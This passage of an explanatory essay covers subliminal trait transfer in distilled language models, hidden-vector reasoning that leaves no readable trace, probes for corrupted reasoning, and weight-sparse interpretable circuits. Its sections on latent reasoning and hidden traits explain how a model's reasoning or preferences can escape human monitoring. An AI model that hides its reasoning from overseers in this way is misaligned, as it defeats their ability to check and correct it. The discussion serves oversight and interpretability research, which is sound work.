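where η is the step size. The last expression can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. A student that started elsewhere has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

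Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. The table covers language models with 160 million parameters. Its last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among students that beat every control.

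| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting model, but it is much weaker. That is reassuring for a small student that learns from an unrelated large model, but less so for DeepSeek's V4, which learned from specialist versions of itself that probably began as the same model. Tang and colleagues also found that on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used, passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than number sequences did.

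Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from LoRA, an efficiency technique that trains a small addition to each table of weights instead of the table itself. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In one of their tests, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but fell to 1.0% at rank 2. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also mostly vanished when they asked the question under a different system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a much smaller model without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

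Statistics may reveal a problem that people can't find by reading the number sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only their frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. Someone who compared the number frequencies with those of an unbiased model might therefore notice that something was wrong, but wouldn't know that it involved animals.

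What researchers have learned about a teacher model may also not hold for its distilled student. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with fewer layers. Some of the teacher's circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a particular task, survived in the student. Circuits collapsed when they needed more layers than the student has.

### Reasoning without words

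Reasoning models write out their steps in text that people can read. Each step takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run once for every token. Developers can avoid much of this computation by letting the model reason in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

Ordinarily, the model turns the vector from its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and uses that token's vector as its next input. In hidden-vector reasoning, it uses the last layer's vector directly as the next input, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) explains. It does this for a set number of steps and then writes its answer. Training does not specify what the intermediate vectors should contain.

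A vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one of 100,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 numbers, the length used in DeepSeek-V3, has room for 114,688 bits at 16 bits per number. A few vectors could in principle replace a long passage of text. However, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that methods that replace text with vectors all give up a reasoning trace that people can read directly.

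Researchers have tried to translate the vectors back into words, but in at least one system they could recover no chain of reasoning. *CALR* (2026) reports that removing or randomizing that system's vectors cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, while replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 42%. The model needed the vectors, but they apparently contained nothing about the problem being solved. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that patterns in hidden vectors may also appear in ordinary models. It recommends changing the vectors and measuring the effect on the output.

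How much people lose depends on how far they could trust the written steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that in ordinary cases a model's hidden states explain its reasoning better than its text does, though less so when the task forces it to write out intermediate results. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that looks for a particular property in the hidden vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites a study in which probes detected bad reasoning in a deliberately corrupted model even when its output looked fine. But someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, while a reader of text may notice an unexpected problem.

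Hidden-vector reasoning contains no information about any subject, so it is a method change and a kind of efficiency engineering. Of the techniques considered here, it best supports the argument about opacity. A hardware stall would make it more attractive because it saves computation on every answer, and it does this by leaving out the text that people read.

### Networks with most connections removed

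Learned systems can also become easier to read. In an ordinary network, each neuron (one of the simple units in a layer) is connected to thousands of numbers and often responds to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each table after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

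They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the network fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

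The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute the average and make the model write too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar capability. Reading the circuit had revealed an error that nobody had tested for, and finding such errors is much of the practical value of legibility.

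Each such circuit took a researcher about a day's work to understand, and all of them do very simple things. Gao and colleagues say that explaining complex behaviour this way would produce enormous circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can also explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

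This sparsity is very different from that of a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 skips most of its experts for each token, but inside an expert nearly all weights are nonzero, and each neuron takes input from all 7,168 numbers that represent the token. If only one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, it would use about seven of them. A chip can skip a whole expert much more easily than zeros scattered through a table of weights, because its matrix units multiply whole blocks at once.

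Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. If price-performance keeps rising by 49% a year, a fixed budget will buy 100 times as much computation in about 12 years and 1,000 times as much in about 17. If price-performance stalls, developers would have to cover the whole increase with bigger budgets. Better kernels and training methods could reduce the extra computation, and Gao and colleagues see plenty of room to improve both. However, they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

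Approaches that need less compute start from a finished model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two, and could then change an ordinary model's choice of quotation mark by adjusting one signal in the sparse model. They suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeatedly removes the least important connections for one behaviour and trains a small LoRA addition so that the remaining connections reproduce the original outputs. This can make the circuit small enough to test exhaustively.

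### Narrow students and machine-written programs

A stall might also lead companies to use many small distilled models, each for one job. These would be as opaque as large models but often easier to test. Suppose a network estimates a battery's condition from three readings, each with 100 possible values. It has a million possible inputs, and a computer can try all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens, too many to try.

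When there are too many inputs to try, engineers can test a sample. If a system gets 3,000 cases right in a row, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, provided the cases are a random sample of those it will handle in use. Such a sample is easier to get for batteries than for general conversation. Subliminal learning is a reason for caution, because a test finds a trait only if it includes a question that brings the trait out. A small language model that a company uses only for tax questions may never show an odd preference, but it could if someone used it for something else.

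General models can also write programs that people can read, as they do in AlphaEvolve. Such a program would run on old hardware with little compute, and an engineer could trace each answer through it. But like the tetracycline rule, it may not include the reasons behind it, because a search that keeps whatever scores best can produce a condition or a constant without explaining why it works. Hand-written systems that developers tuned by experiment already had this problem. Anyone could read the value of a passed pawn in the old Stockfish, but often the only reason for the exact number was that the program had won more games with it.

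An engineer can ask the model to give a reason for every rule it writes, although the experiments on faithfulness suggest that a plausible reason may not be the real one. This is less of a problem for a medical rule than it seems, because a doctor can check whether tetracycline stains children's teeth without knowing how the model came up with the rule. But a model could write 6,200 rules much faster than experts could check them.
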